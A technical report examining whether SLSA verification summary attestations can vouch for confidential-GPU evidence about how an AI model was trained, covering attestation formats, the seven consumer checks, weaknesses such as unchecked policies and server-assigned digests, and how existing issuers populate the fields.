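# SLSA Verification Summary Attestations for Confidential AI Training Evidence

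## Signed provenance, hardware evidence and the problem of secrecy

A verification summary attestation (VSA) is a signed statement that a named verifier has checked a piece of software against a written policy, and it records whether the software passed. The format is part of SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a specification from the Open Source Security Foundation for protecting software against tampering between source code and user. A company that sells closed-source software can give its customers a VSA instead of its build records. According to SLSA, a company might do this because it has a legal duty to keep a supplier's name confidential, or because it doesn't want to reveal that a release contains a security patch still under embargo.

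Some GPUs can now sign evidence of the firmware and settings they are running, and an AI developer could use that evidence to support its claims about how it trained a model. But the same evidence exposes information the developer would rather keep secret. Whether a summary can replace the evidence depends on both software supply-chain security and confidential computing, two engineering fields that use some of the same words for different things.

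### Digests, signatures and statements

A digest is a short fingerprint that a cryptographic hash function computes from a file. SHA-256, the usual choice, turns an input of any size into 256 bits. Changing a single bit of the input gives an unrelated digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same digest. Older functions lack that last property, and SLSA's list of threats includes an attacker who crafts a malicious file with the same MD5 hash as a harmless one. A checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights, can take up hundreds of gigabytes, while its SHA-256 digest fits in 64 characters. Signed documents therefore include the digest instead of the file.

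A signer signs data with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly those bytes. The simplest practice is to sign the artifact (the file or set of files) directly. The weakness of this, according to SLSA, is that a bare signature conveys one bit of information, and the signer and reader have to agree beforehand on what it means. It could mean "we built this" or "this is fit for release", and each additional meaning needs its own set of keys. An attestation, in the supply-chain sense, is a written statement of the meaning, which the signer then signs.

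SLSA recommends the attestation format from in-toto, a Cloud Native Computing Foundation project. Under in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, each statement has a subject, a predicate type and a predicate. The subject lists artifacts, each with its digest and optionally a name. The predicate type is a URI that identifies the kind of claim, and the predicate contains the claim in the structure defined for that type. A build record and a vulnerability scan can therefore share the same outer format. A VSA is another predicate type, with fields for the verifier, the policy and the result.

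Software matches subjects purely by digest, so a checkpoint's attestations still apply after it is renamed. Fine-tuning the checkpoint, converting it to a lower numerical precision, or saving the same weights in a different arrangement of files produces new digests that the old attestations do not cover. If a statement lists several digests for one artifact, agreement on any one of them counts as a match, so the binding is only as strong as the weakest hash function the reader accepts.

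The statement travels in an envelope, for which SLSA recommends DSSE (Dead Simple Signing Envelope). Sigstore's *package dsse* shows its fields: a payload *p*, a payload type *t* and one or more signatures. The signer signs the string

"DSSEv1" ‖ len(*t*) ‖ *t* ‖ len(*p*) ‖ *p*

where ‖ joins the parts with a space between them and len gives a length. Since the signature covers the type as well as the payload, an attacker cannot take a message signed as one kind of document and pass it off as another. The lengths fix where the type ends and the payload begins.

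### Provenance and the Build levels

Provenance is an attestation that records how, where and from what inputs someone produced an artifact. In SLSA's format, the predicate has two parts. The first describes the inputs: the kind of build, the parameters the user set and the dependencies the build fetched. The second describes the particular run, and its most important field, builder.id, identifies the platform that ran it. That identifier represents everything a reader must trust for the record to be accurate, including the platform's hardware and staff. Even at SLSA's highest current level, the list of dependencies is complete only on a best-effort basis. This is a gap for training runs, because the datasets would most naturally go in that list.

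SLSA's Build track grades provenance by how hard it is to forge. Level 0 has no requirements. At Level 1, provenance exists and catches mistakes, but it may be unsigned, so anyone can fake it. At Level 2, a hosted build platform generates and signs the provenance, which prevents tampering after the build and deters people who would risk dismissal or legal consequences. Level 3 requires a hardened platform that prevents builds from influencing one another and keeps signing keys out of reach of user-controlled build steps. Forging provenance at this level requires an exploit that SLSA considers beyond most adversaries.

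All of this assumes a well-meaning producer. SLSA is meant to reduce insider risk inside an organisation the consumer already trusts, and for closed-source software it offers no solution to a malicious producer. A developer that trains on its own cluster is both the producer and the platform operator, so its signed provenance is only its own claim in a standard format. *Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) makes the general point that ordinary build records prove only that some system made a statement, not that the statement is true. Arko and Asad propose having the processor attest to the record. Both work for Confidential.ai, a company that develops such tools.

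### Evidence from hardware

The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) defines a trusted execution environment (TEE) as one that gives some assurance that outsiders cannot view or alter the data in use inside it, or alter its code. Outsiders include the host operating system, the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines), the administrators and the owner of the machine. The Consortium says it aims to make attacks by the machine's owner uneconomic, and it treats sophisticated physical attacks on the chip as out of scope.

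Normally the customer of a TEE is a company that rents a cloud machine and wants protection from the cloud provider. When the TEE is used to support a claim about training, outsiders may instead doubt the party that wrote the code inside it, and isolation does not restrain that party. The hardware's ability to prove which code the TEE loaded is more useful to outsiders.

That proof starts with a measurement of the software. Current Intel and AMD server processors, through features called TDX and SEV-SNP respectively, can run a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts with keys unavailable to the hypervisor. Arko and Asad describe how the secure part of the processor takes a digest of each layer of software as it loads, from firmware and kernel up to user programs, and combines the digests into one value, so a change in any layer changes the final value. The processor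 then signs a report containing that value, using a key that traces back to the chip maker. This launch measurement covers only the starting state. The evidence shows what the software later read and computed only if the measured software records it.

A confidential GPU extends this protection to the chip that performs most of the training computation. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, explain that NVIDIA introduced the feature in its Hopper generation and kept it in Blackwell. It works only alongside a processor with TDX or SEV. A root of trust on the die checks the GPU's identity and lets it run only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. Data moves between processor and GPU either through "bounce buffers", which are unprotected memory pages that hold only encrypted data, or, where both chips support it, over a link with built-in encryption.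 *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that also encrypts the NVLink connections between GPUs. A remote party checks that system by examining the processor's signed report, called a quote, together with the GPU's own report.

Outside researchers can inspect only part of this system. For *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), researchers instrumented the GPU kernel module, the only open-source component, and had to speculate about the workings of parts their experiments could not reach.

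A measurement is useful only when compared with a reference value, which is a measurement known to be good. NVIDIA signs and publishes reference values for its GPU firmware and drivers, and hosts them outside its customers' infrastructure so that a compromised machine cannot tamper with them. NVIDIA does not publish reference values for a developer's own training code. Someone has to work out what measurement that code should produce, and few people can do that if the code is secret.

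Even a correct measurement could be an old one that the machine is replaying. To rule this out, the verifier first sends a nonce, an unpredictable number used once. In the typical exchange the Consortium describes, the machine passes the nonce to its trusted hardware, which signs it together with the measurements. The verifier checks the signature, compares the measurements with the reference values and looks for its own nonce in the signed report. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists separate results for whether the nonce matches and whether the measurements match.

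A matching nonce shows only that the hardware signed after the verifier chose the nonce. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, note that the signed values may be much older than the signature. A verifier who arrives after a training run has finished also cannot have sent nonces during it. In *PAL*M* (2026), a framework for proving properties of generative models on TDX machines with H100 GPUs, a separate "initiator" requests the evidence and supplies a challenge where freshness matters, and the verifier examines the evidence later. The verifier then has to determine who the initiator was and whether the developer controlled it.

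### Two meanings of "attestation"

Most of the field takes its vocabulary from RFC 9334, an architecture set out by Birkholz and colleagues and published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) in 2023. An attester, typically a device, produces evidence about itself. A verifier appraises the evidence against reference values and a policy, and issues an attestation result. A relying party then applies its own policy to that result to decide what to do. The device signs the evidence and the verifier signs the result, so a relying party needs a trust relationship only with the verifier, which deals with the various chip makers. *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, 2025), an IETF standard for encoding evidence and attestation results, allows a verifier to report its comparison of measurements only as pass or fail, and leaves each relying party to find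 out what rules the verifier applied.

RFC 9334 describes two ways for evidence to reach a verifier. In the background-check model, the attester gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to a verifier, much as an employer checks an applicant's references. In the passport model, the attester sends its evidence directly to the verifier and then shows relying parties only the result, much as a citizen gives a birth certificate to the passport office but shows border guards only the passport. The background-check model may expose the evidence to the relying party, so a developer that wants secrecy will use the passport model.

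In RFC 9334, "attestation" means the whole procedure by which a machine proves its state to a remote party. In SLSA and in-toto, it means a signed statement about an artifact, which anyone with a key can make, even if the statement is false. SLSA warns readers not to confuse the two. It is safest to use "attestation" only for the signed statement and to call what the chip signs "hardware evidence". A VSA is an attestation in the supply-chain sense, but in the training case it serves the same purpose as what RFC 9334 calls an attestation result.

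Both kinds of signature can also cover the same document. Kettle, the system that Arko and Asad built for compiling software, writes ordinary SLSA provenance inside a confidential virtual machine. It puts the document's digest in a spare field of the hardware report, so the chip's signature covers the provenance too. SLSA is moving in the same direction with a draft Build Environment track, not part of version 1.2, which would check a build machine's state at boot against known-good values.

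### The case and the argument

Suppose a developer trains a 70-billion-parameter language model on 4,096 confidential GPUs. Each server has eight GPUs and runs one confidential virtual machine, so there are 512 virtual machines. A complete round of hardware evidence contains 4,608 signed reports, one for every GPU and one for every virtual machine. The developer declares which code and datasets it used and how much computation the run took. A customer about to deploy the model wants assurance that its checkpoint came from that run, and a regulator wants assurance that the declaration is accurate. The developer will show its evidence only to a verifier, which appraises it and signs a summary. The customer and the regulator then have to decide how much to trust that summary.

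| In the training case | SLSA's term | RFC 9334's term |
|---|---|---|
| The developer and its machines | Producer | Attester (the machines) |
| The party that appraises and signs | Verifier | Verifier |
| The customer and the regulator | Consumer | Relying party |
| The summary | VSA | Attestation result |

The verifier in this case has a wider job than the attestation services that chip makers already run, because it must also prove to outsiders how the training went. The existing services establish that chips are authentic and in a known state. Intel describes a set-up with two independent verifiers, its own Trust Authority and NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service, which appraises the GPU. NVIDIA lists AI training among the uses of its attestation suite, but the purpose there is to protect sensitive data during training.

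When the verifier marks a checkpoint as passed, the customer and the regulator would like to conclude that the developer trained the model as declared. That conclusion depends on six premises. If any of them is false, the conclusion does not follow, though the developer may still have told the truth.

1. The summary is authentic and about this checkpoint. The verifier's key made the signature, and the digest in the summary is the digest of the file the customer holds.
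2. The evidence covers the whole run. A full set of 4,608 reports from the first day is silent about a later stage of training on other machines.
3. The policy expresses what the relying party needs. A run on undeclared data can pass a policy that demands only authentic GPUs with current firmware.
4. The evidence is genuine. Anyone who extracts a signing key from a chip can sign whatever measurements they like.
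5. The verdict still holds. Researchers may find a flaw in the firmware a month after the verifier signs.
6. The verifier is honest, competent and uncompromised. SLSA states plainly that a VSA gives no protection against a compromised verifier, for instance one with a malicious insider.

A customer can test authenticity on its own with the verifier's public key and a copy of the checkpoint, and can judge the policy if the verifier publishes it. Coverage and genuineness are harder to check because the verifier keeps the evidence needed to establish them, so a customer who doubts the verifier has no independent reason to accept either claim.

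## What a verification summary attestation says and how it is checked

Of the six premises, the SLSA format alone can establish only that the summary is authentic and about this checkpoint. The current version of the specification, 1.2, came out in November 2025 (SLSA, 2025). It recommends the VSA format but does not require it, so a verifier can follow the rest of SLSA and issue its verdicts in another format.

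### Two purposes

The first of SLSA's two reasons for the format is that it lets a consumer delegate verification. To judge an artifact from scratch, a consumer has to collect the attestations for it and everything it depends on, then apply a policy to them. With a summary, the consumer can instead rely on the decision of a party it trusts. Oracle's *Verification Summary Attestations* adds a related use in Macaron, a tool that checks software components against policies, where a stored summary avoids repeating a resource-intensive verification.

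The second reason is confidentiality, as with the undisclosed supplier and the embargoed patch. In both examples, the producer hides a fairly small fact in an otherwise ordinary build record, and the patch stops being secret once the embargo ends. An AI developer would want to hide most of its evidence, perhaps permanently.

A consumer that delegates verification for convenience can respond to doubts by asking for the underlying records and redoing part of the work, but a consumer that receives a summary because the records are secret cannot. The format has no field to distinguish these situations, and the checking procedure is the same for both.

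### The fields

Suppose an audit firm appraises the evidence for the developer's 70-billion-parameter model and signs a summary. The table shows what the summary might contain. The subject belongs to the outer in-toto statement, and the other fields make up the predicate.

| Field | Status in version 1.2 | Possible value in the training case |
|---|---|---|
| subject | Required | SHA-256 digest of each file in the checkpoint |
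| verifier.id | Required | URI of the firm's training-appraisal service |
| verifier.version | Optional | Version of the software that appraised the GPU reports |
| timeVerified | Optional | 14:00 UTC on 3 March 2026 |
| resourceUri | Required | Download address of release 1.0 of the model |
| policy | Required, with a URI; digest recommended | Address and digest of the firm's rules, fourth edition |
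| inputAttestations | Optional | Digests of the developer's provenance and the hardware reports |
| verificationResult | Required | PASSED |
| verifiedLevels | Required | AUDITOR_TRAINING_RUN_APPRAISED |
| dependencyLevels | Optional | Absent |
| slsaVersion | Optional | 1.2 |

A checkpoint of this size usually consists of several files. Each entry in the subject stands for one artifact, so the firm lists every file and the customer has to match them all. If the customer matches only one file out of thirty, an attacker could still have replaced the other twenty-nine. If a summary covers both a base model and a version tuned for chat, a customer who asked for the chat model but received the base model will still find matching digests. The customer could detect the swap from the optional name beside each digest, but in-toto leaves the meaning of names to the producer and consumer. They also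 have to agree on acceptable hash algorithms, and if the two sets of digests have no algorithm in common, the subject doesn't match.

In-toto's Go library, documented on pkg.go.dev, defines errors for a statement that lacks a subject, a digest, a predicate type or a predicate. Those errors concern the outer statement, so the customer's software needs its own test for a predicate that lacks a verifier or a verdict.

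SLSA requires the verifier's identifier to reflect "the trust base that consumers care about" and lets the issuer decide how detailed to make it. If the audit firm uses one identifier for both its training appraisals and its routine software scans, a customer cannot accept the appraisals and refuse the scans by identifier alone. The optional version field records which tool versions the firm used. Without it, a customer who hears of a bug in one release of the appraisal software cannot tell from the summary whether it affected the verdict.

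The timestamp gives the time of the verification, which may be months after the training. Without it, the customer cannot tell from the predicate whether the firm reached its verdict before or after researchers disclosed a firmware flaw, and the format has no expiry date to use instead. None of the standard checks examines the timestamp, so they will not catch an incorrect one.

The signature may come with a separate indication of time. In Sigstore's default signing procedure, the signer receives a certificate that expires after ten minutes, signs, and uploads the signature to a public log. Anyone who later checks the signature must establish that the certificate was valid when the signer used it. This helps to date the signature, and the firm presumably finished its appraisal before signing, but it does not show how old the evidence was.

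The policy entry must contain a URI and should contain a digest, which a customer can compare with a hash of the document at that address. Without the digest, the firm could revise the document after signing, and a customer reading it a year later might not know that the rules were weaker on the day of the appraisal. Even if the firm keeps its policy private, a regulator that later obtains a copy can use the digest to confirm that it is the edition identified in the summary.

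The list of input attestations identifies the evidence behind the verdict. A verifier may omit the list, but a list with any entries must include every attestation the verifier used, each with its digest. This makes it hard for the firm to substitute better records when someone questions the verdict. The rule is less helpful for hardware evidence, because a report signed by a GPU is not an attestation in SLSA's sense. A verifier could list the developer's provenance, leave out all 4,608 hardware reports and arguably still comply.

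Each entry should also have a URI for fetching the attestation. SLSA 0.2 explained that such a URI works only for a requester with permission to read the file, so the list does not require the developer to publish anything. However, even the number of entries reveals some information.

The summary gives only the number of dependencies at each SLSA level. SLSA's example has five dependencies at Build Level 3, seven at Level 2 and one at Level 1. A reader learns that at least one of the thirteen is weak, but not which one. The verifier gets these counts by checking the provenance of each dependency in turn or by relying on other VSAs, so a reader may have to trust several verifiers.

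A verifier that omits the dependency field makes no claim about dependencies, but one that includes the field and leaves it empty claims that the artifact has none. That claim would be false for a model trained on datasets and built with software libraries, yet a programmer could make it by accident by writing empty brackets instead of omitting the field.

The last field in the table gives the version of SLSA that the verifier used. If it is missing, the reader should assume an unspecified 1.x version.

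A verifier may add its own fields, and consumers must ignore any they do not recognise. This lets older software read newer summaries, but it also means that software can miss a caveat placed in an added field. If the audit firm uses such a field to record that its evidence covers only the first forty days of training, most customers' software will skip it and report an unqualified pass. The firm should put the limit in the policy or in the value it reports under verifiedLevels, where customers can check for it.

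### The seven checks

SLSA requires a consumer to perform seven checks, each of which prevents a particular substitution.

1. Verify the signature on the envelope with a key from a preconfigured root of trust. This stops an attacker from forging a summary or changing FAILED to PASSED in a genuine one. The customer has to get the key independently of the developer, since a developer that supplied both the key and the summary could have made both.
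2. Match the subject to the digest of the artifact. This stops a developer from obtaining a pass for a small, carefully documented model and attaching it to a different one. The customer has to compute the digest from its own copy of the files.
3. Confirm that the predicate type is SLSA's identifier for version 1 of the VSA format. The audit firm may sign test reports and build records with the same key, and this check stops software from reading one of those as a summary.
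4. Match the verifier named in the summary to the key that made the signature. This stops one trusted signer from issuing verdicts in another's name.
5. Compare the resource URI with the expected value. This stops a genuine file with a genuine pass from standing in for a different product or release.
6. Confirm that the verification result is PASSED. A summary of a failed appraisal also has a valid signature and the right digest, so software that omitted this check might accept it.
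7. Confirm that verifiedLevels contains the expected value. This stops a pass against a weak requirement from satisfying a demand for a strong one. If the issuer leaves the list empty, the customer has nothing to match.

Checking the resource URI can catch a substituted release even when the digest matches. Suppose the developer's January checkpoint passed verification, someone then found a defect in it, and the developer released a corrected checkpoint in June. An attacker who controls a download site offers the January files as the June release. The signature, digest, verifier and result all pass their checks because the January summary is genuine, but its resource URI doesn't match the one expected for the June release.

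Version 1.2 advises the verifier to use as the URI the address where the producer expects consumers to download the artifact. If the verifier uses a different URI, the producer has to tell consumers through a separate channel which one to expect. The download address works well when each release has its own. If the developer puts every release at the same address, the January and June summaries will have the same URI, and the customer will need another way to recognise an old release.

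None of the seven checks covers the policy. Checking it falls under an optional SLSA step, in which the consumer verifies any other fields that matter for its purpose. For a trained model this is a serious omission. Suppose the audit firm offers a basic policy, which requires only authentic GPUs with current firmware, and a full policy, which also requires evidence about the datasets. The checkpoint passes the basic policy and fails the full one. The firm signs a summary of each result, and the developer sends customers the summary for the basic policy.

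If the firm reports a different value under verifiedLevels for each policy, a customer who expects the value for the full policy will reject the summary. If the firm uses one value for both, all seven checks succeed, and only a customer who also compares the policy entry with the policy they expect will notice the problem. A customer relying on a training summary should therefore always make that comparison and refuse a summary that has no policy digest.

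### Pairing signers with verifiers

For the fourth check, the consumer must keep a list of which keys may sign for which verifiers. SLSA requires consumers to accept only specific pairs of signer and verifier. In its example, GitHub can sign for the GitHub Actions verifier and Google for the Google Cloud Deploy verifier, but GitHub cannot sign for Google Cloud Deploy.

A customer might trust ten keys, one belonging to the audit firm and nine to services that scan ordinary software. If the customer's software accepted any trusted key with any verifier's name, a thief who stole one of the nine could sign a passing summary for a model and name the audit firm as its verifier. If the software accepted only listed pairs of key and verifier name, the thief would need the audit firm's key. Some tools already implement this rule. Gradle's *Release History* records that in December 2025 one product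 gained a way to bind signing keys "to prevent verifier impersonation".

If two services share a key, the rule does not protect one when the other is compromised. If the audit firm signs its automated scans and its training appraisals with the same key, a thief who steals it from the scanning system can also forge appraisals. SLSA recommends that a build platform use a separate signing identity for each mode of operation whose security differs, and it would be sensible for verifiers to do the same.

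### Full delegation or a specific level

SLSA illustrates the procedure with two examples that differ only in the final check.

In the first case, a consumer wants a verifier to decide whether to accept an artifact as a particular resource. The consumer expects verifiedLevels to contain SLSA_BUILD_LEVEL_UNEVALUATED, which means that the issuer makes no claim about the artifact's Build level. SLSA compares this arrangement to traditional code signing and notes that any expected value works if the producer and consumer agree on it beforehand. The consumer needs no further checks because it has delegated the whole decision to the verifier. In effect, it gets a yes-or-no answer, as it would from a bare signature, although the summary also names a policy and a resource, which could help if someone later disputes the decision.

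In the second example, the consumer requires Build Level 2 or higher, so it accepts either SLSA_BUILD_LEVEL_2 or SLSA_BUILD_LEVEL_3. According to SLSA, verifying this summary mitigates the same threats as verifying the artifact's provenance directly. This is true only if the verifier examined the provenance properly.

Both examples have the consumer check that a field called slsaResult is PASSED, but the format has no such field. SLSA corrected the name to verificationResult in the list of checks for version 1.2 but did not update the examples. Software that follows the examples literally will not find a verdict, which is harmless only if it treats a missing verdict as a failure.

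A training summary is closer to the full-delegation example. A customer could demand Build Level 3, but that would help little if the developer operates the build platform. No current SLSA level indicates that hardware evidence supported the developer's declaration. The verifier can report that it did not evaluate the Build level or define its own value.

### Custom values and verified properties

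The standard values under verifiedLevels combine the prefix SLSA_, a track name and a level. A summary may report only the highest level the artifact reached on each track, because each level implies those below it. Issuers may also use custom values that do not begin with SLSA_. The audit firm can therefore write AUDITOR_TRAINING_RUN_APPRAISED but not SLSA_TRAINING_LEVEL_3, which readers would mistake for a level that SLSA had defined.

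SLSA attaches no meaning to custom values. One firm might write TRAINING_RUN_APPRAISED after examining every hardware report, and another might write the same words after sampling fifty. For a custom value, the seventh check establishes only that the expected string is present, so the customer has to learn what it means from the verifier's policy. Custom values also have no built-in order, so software cannot tell which of two is stricter the way it can with Build Levels 2 and 3.

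SLSA defines two "verified properties" for facts that do not fit a level, and a verifier may include them in the same list. SLSA_SOURCE_TWO_PARTY_REVIEWED means that two trusted people reviewed the source code associated with the artifact. A verifier may issue it only under the review requirements of the Source track, the part of SLSA on how an organisation writes and manages code. It can accompany any Source level. An AI developer could earn this property for its training code, but a customer could not learn from it which data the code later read.

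SLSA_BUILD_REPRODUCED means that two or more builders have reproduced the artifact. The verifier must have build provenance from at least two independently operated platforms that it trusts. This would be strong evidence for a trained model, because the developer and a second operator would both have to take part in any deception. But repeating a training run on 4,096 GPUs would be extremely expensive, and the second run might still not reproduce the model. Changing the order in which GPUs add floating-point numbers can alter the result slightly, and any difference in the weights produces a different digest.

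### Changes since version 0.1

The earliest format, SLSA 0.1, gave the verifier less freedom. It required the time of verification and the dependency counts, and it allowed only one result, which had to be FAILED or a level from SLSA_LEVEL_0 to SLSA_LEVEL_4. It had no separate resource field and put the artifact's URI in the subject's name.

Version 0.2 added the required resource URI and the optional list of input attestations. In that version, an empty list meant that the verifier had reached its decision without attestations. Later versions dropped the sentence that said so, and an empty list no longer shows whether the verifier looked at any. SLSA 1.0 then made the dependency counts optional and allowed verifiedLevels to hold several results and custom values. Before it allowed custom values, a verifier could not have reported a training verdict in its own terms.

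SLSA (2025) replaced version 1.0 with version 1.1 in April. The new version helps the relying party by introducing the seven checks, the field for the verifier's tools and the recommendation to include a policy digest. It also made the time of verification optional, which does not help the relying party. SLSA's *What's new in SLSA v1.1* describes the release as adding content without changing the meaning of the specification. It does not mention the timestamp change, which appears only in the VSA format's own history.

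Versions 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 share one predicate type, so a customer cannot tell from it whether to expect a timestamp. The slsaVersion field would show this, but like the timestamp, it is optional. A customer who needs to know when the appraisal took place has to ask the verifier to include the time, and has to reject summaries without it.

Version 1.2 added the Source track, the verified properties and the advice on resource URIs. No later release has replaced it. In October 2026 SLSA's working draft had the same predicate type, fields and seven checks. The draft mentions verified properties in its definition of permitted results, while version 1.2 mentions them elsewhere. If SLSA adopts the draft Build Environment track, verifiers could also use the existing naming pattern to report a level for the state of the build machine.

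In-toto has also added a separate predicate called Simple Verification Result, according to release notes reproduced in GitLab's *Go*, an automated software-update notice. This does not change the VSA format.

### What a correctly checked pass asserts

Suppose a customer runs the seven checks on the audit firm's summary, compares the policy digest as well, and finds everything in order. The customer can then conclude the following:

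> Someone with the audit firm's signing key stated that the firm had checked the files with these digests, presented as release 1.0 of the model, against this version of its policy, and that the files had passed.

This satisfies the first premise, as long as the firm has kept its key secure. Whether the statement is true depends on the firm.

The customer also needs the weight files for the second check. Someone who uses the model only through an online service cannot compute the digest of the weights on the provider's servers, so the provider could show a genuine summary for one checkpoint while running another. A regulator has the same difficulty unless it obtains a copy. A customer who has the files has to check them before converting them to a lower precision, because conversion changes the digest.

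A pass does not mean that the firm examined any particular piece of evidence, or that the evidence covered the whole run. A summary can be valid without listing any inputs. A pass also does not rule out a failure under a stricter policy, since the developer chooses which summaries to show and no check requires the customer to look for others. SLSA levels do not measure quality, and according to SLSA they do not show whether programmers followed secure coding practices. Similarly, a pass on a checkpoint does not mean that the model is safe or accurate unless the policy requires the verifier to test for that.

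## How existing issuers fill in their summaries

Several companies already issue VSAs for ordinary software, and Google gives the fullest public instructions for checking one. Its VSAs cover the disk images that start the machines in Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE), a cloud service that runs customers' software on clusters of machines. Each cluster has nodes, which run the customer's programs, and a control plane, which manages the nodes. Google operates the control plane, so customers depend on Google to tell them what software is on it.

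Sghiouar and Levy (2025) announced in January, in *How we're making GKE more transparent with supply-chain attestation and SLSA*, that Google had begun publishing the summaries on GitHub, in separate folders for control-plane and node images. Google also had to change its logs so that the record of a machine's creation includes the numeric ID of its image. The ID is needed because names can be reused: someone could delete an image and create a different one under the same name, but the new image would have a different ID. Customers with new clusters on version 1.29 or later now receive these records for the control plane too.

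### Checking a Kubernetes Engine image

Google Cloud's *Verify GKE control plane VM integrity* gives the procedure for a control-plane machine.

1. The customer searches its logs for the record of the machine's creation and copies the name and ID of the image on the boot disk. The ID in Google's example is 9046093115864736653.
2. In the GitHub repository, the customer finds the file whose name combines that image name and ID, and downloads it. This file is the summary.
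3. The customer copies Google's public key from the instructions and installs slsa-verifier, a free tool from the SLSA project.
4. The customer runs the tool's verify-vsa command with the arguments below.

| Argument | What the customer supplies | What the tool does with it |
|---|---|---|
| attestation-path | Location of the downloaded file | Reads the summary |
| public-key-path | Location of Google's public key | Verifies the signature |
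| public-key-id | Google's own name for the key | Matches the key name in the envelope |
| verifier-id | Address of Google's "bcid_package_enforcer", version 0.1 | Compares it with the verifier in the summary |
| subject-digest | Image ID from the log | Compares it with the subject |
| resource-uri | Image name from the log, with a fixed prefix | Compares it with the resource URI |
| verified-level (used twice) | BCID_L1 and SLSA_BUILD_LEVEL_2 | Looks for both values under verifiedLevels |

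If everything matches, the tool reports that verification passed. The arguments correspond to five of SLSA's seven checks. The other two cover the predicate type and the verdict, whose correct values are the same in every summary, so the customer doesn't supply them. The customer pairs the signer with the verifier by giving the key and the verifier's address in the same command.

SLSA's documentation for slsa-verifier marks the verified-level argument as optional, although the specification requires that check. The tool has no argument for the policy, the time of verification or the input attestations, but a customer can have it print the summary and then read those fields.

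In a separate part of Google Cloud's procedure, monitoring compares each phase of the machine's boot sequence with a known-good baseline and writes a pass or fail to the customer's log. The summary concerns the image, and these log entries connect the image to a running machine.

### What the customer has to take from Google

The subject of a GKE summary is an image ID that Google assigns. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* describes this ID as a 64-bit integer "defined by the server". It does not depend on the image's contents, so even a customer with a complete copy of the image could not recompute it. According to SLSA, in-toto allows non-cryptographic digest types, so this is permitted, but it makes the subject check much weaker. The customer learns only that Google's log and summary contain the same number, and the check would still pass if the contents changed and the ID did not.

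An AI developer that offers its model only through an online service could copy this arrangement by numbering its checkpoints, obtaining a summary for each number and including the number with every response. Customers could then check that the number in a response matched the one in the summary, but they would still have to trust the developer to run the checkpoint with that number.

Google builds the image, runs the machine, writes the log, appraises the image and signs the summary, so the procedure can't protect a customer against Google as a company. But it can expose wrongdoing by an employee, such as starting one customer's control plane from an altered image. An accurate log would show an ID with no summary on GitHub, and the employee would have to get a summary signed or falsify the log to hide this. Because the repository is public, customers can also see whether Google has published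 a summary for an image that nobody else uses.

One of the two asserted levels, BCID_L1, is Google's own. Google Cloud tells customers to expect this value but does not define it. *Binary Authorization for Borg*, Google's 2024 description of the checks software must pass before running in its production systems, does not mention it. In that internal system, Google's teams can see data on how well one another's software conforms to policy. GKE customers can confirm that the string BCID_L1 is present, but they have no public account of what it adds to Build Level 2.

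The summary has to name a policy, but neither the announcement nor the instructions direct customers to a policy they can read or to the build attestations behind the verdict. A GKE customer who follows the instructions therefore gets a verdict and a level, but not the rules or evidence used to reach them.

Google appears to use an image ID for this product by choice, not because its verifier requires one. A script for the Bazel build tool's public package registry (Bazel, 2025) accepts summaries from the same verifier, signed with the same key, but computes the SHA-256 digest of the package file and uses that as the subject. The script is weak evidence that Google has issued such summaries, because it omits the hash algorithm label that slsa-verifier's documentation asks for, and that part of the script may not have been used much. It does show that a customer who trusts Google's key for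 machine images may also be trusting it for quite different software. Both kinds of summary have the same verifier address, so the customer would have to tell them apart by resource URI.

### Four other approaches

The table compares Google's summaries with four others. Macaron is Oracle's policy-checking tool. SignPath is a service that signs software on behalf of its publishers. Provenance Governor is a Gradle product that checks packages against an organisation's policies. The last column describes a sample attestation for SLSA's Source track from a guest post on the SLSA website. The sample is made up but uses real values from an open-source project, and its verifier is gittuf, a tool that enforces rules on code repositories. A dash means the issuer's documentation does not describe the field.

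| Field | Google (GKE) | Macaron | SignPath | Provenance Governor | Source track sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| subject | Image ID | Package URL, with a SHA-256 digest only for artifacts | SHA-256 digest | – | Git commit hash |
| verifier.id | Google's package enforcer | The Macaron tool | SignPath | Address that includes the package and policy scan | The gittuf tool |
| resourceUri | Image name | Package URL | Publisher's certificate details | Package URL | Repository address |
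| policy | – | Full text, no URI or digest | – | URI and digest | URI, no digest |
| inputAttestations | – | Absent | – | Listed | Absent |
| timeVerified | – | Present | – | Present | Present |
| verifiedLevels | BCID_L1, Build Level 2 | Empty | Build Level 3 | Absent | Source Level 3 |

Oracle's Macaron summaries contain the complete policy instead of a URI and digest. This breaks a rule of the specification, but readers don't have to fetch the policy or wonder whether someone has edited it since. In Oracle's example, the policy requires a component to pass three Macaron checks, including one that provenance is available. The policy identifies the checks only by name, so readers still have to find out what each one did in version 0.6.0 of the tool.

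The other departures make Macaron's summaries harder to use. The documented version always leaves verifiedLevels empty, so the consumer has no level to match. The verifier's identifier is the tool's address, which is the same whoever runs it, so consumers would have to identify the party they are trusting from the signing key alone. In Oracle's example, a check of slsa-verifier's source repository, the subject is a package URL with no digest. slsa-verifier needs a digest to match, so it could not verify this summary.

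SignPath does not follow the recommendation to use the download address as the resource URI. SignPath's *Attestations* explains that the field contains the fingerprint and subject of the publisher's certificate and indicates whether a trusted authority issued it. SLSA permits this because SignPath tells consumers which value to expect. Consumers can use the value to confirm who published a file, but every release signed with the same certificate has the same resource URI, so they cannot use the field to detect an old release offered as a new one.

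Gradle's *Verification Summary Predicate* describes the most complete record of how the verifier reached its decision. The record has a policy URI with a digest, the time, the product version and a list of input attestations, which can include the detailed results of the policy scan. It leaves out verifiedLevels, which SLSA requires. In the example, the verifier's identifier includes the package name and version, so a consumer that keeps a list of exact key and verifier pairs would need a new entry for each release. The policy and input addresses are relative paths, which help only a reader who knows the server and has access to it. The digest given for the input attestation is that of an empty file, so the example is an illustration rather than a real summary.

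The Source track sample follows the specification closely, apart from the missing policy digest. A Git commit hash is a suitable subject because anyone with a copy of the commit can recompute it. SLSA's *Source* also advises consumers to compare the branch names attached to the subject, because otherwise an attacker could offer a commit from an experimental branch as if it came from the release branch.

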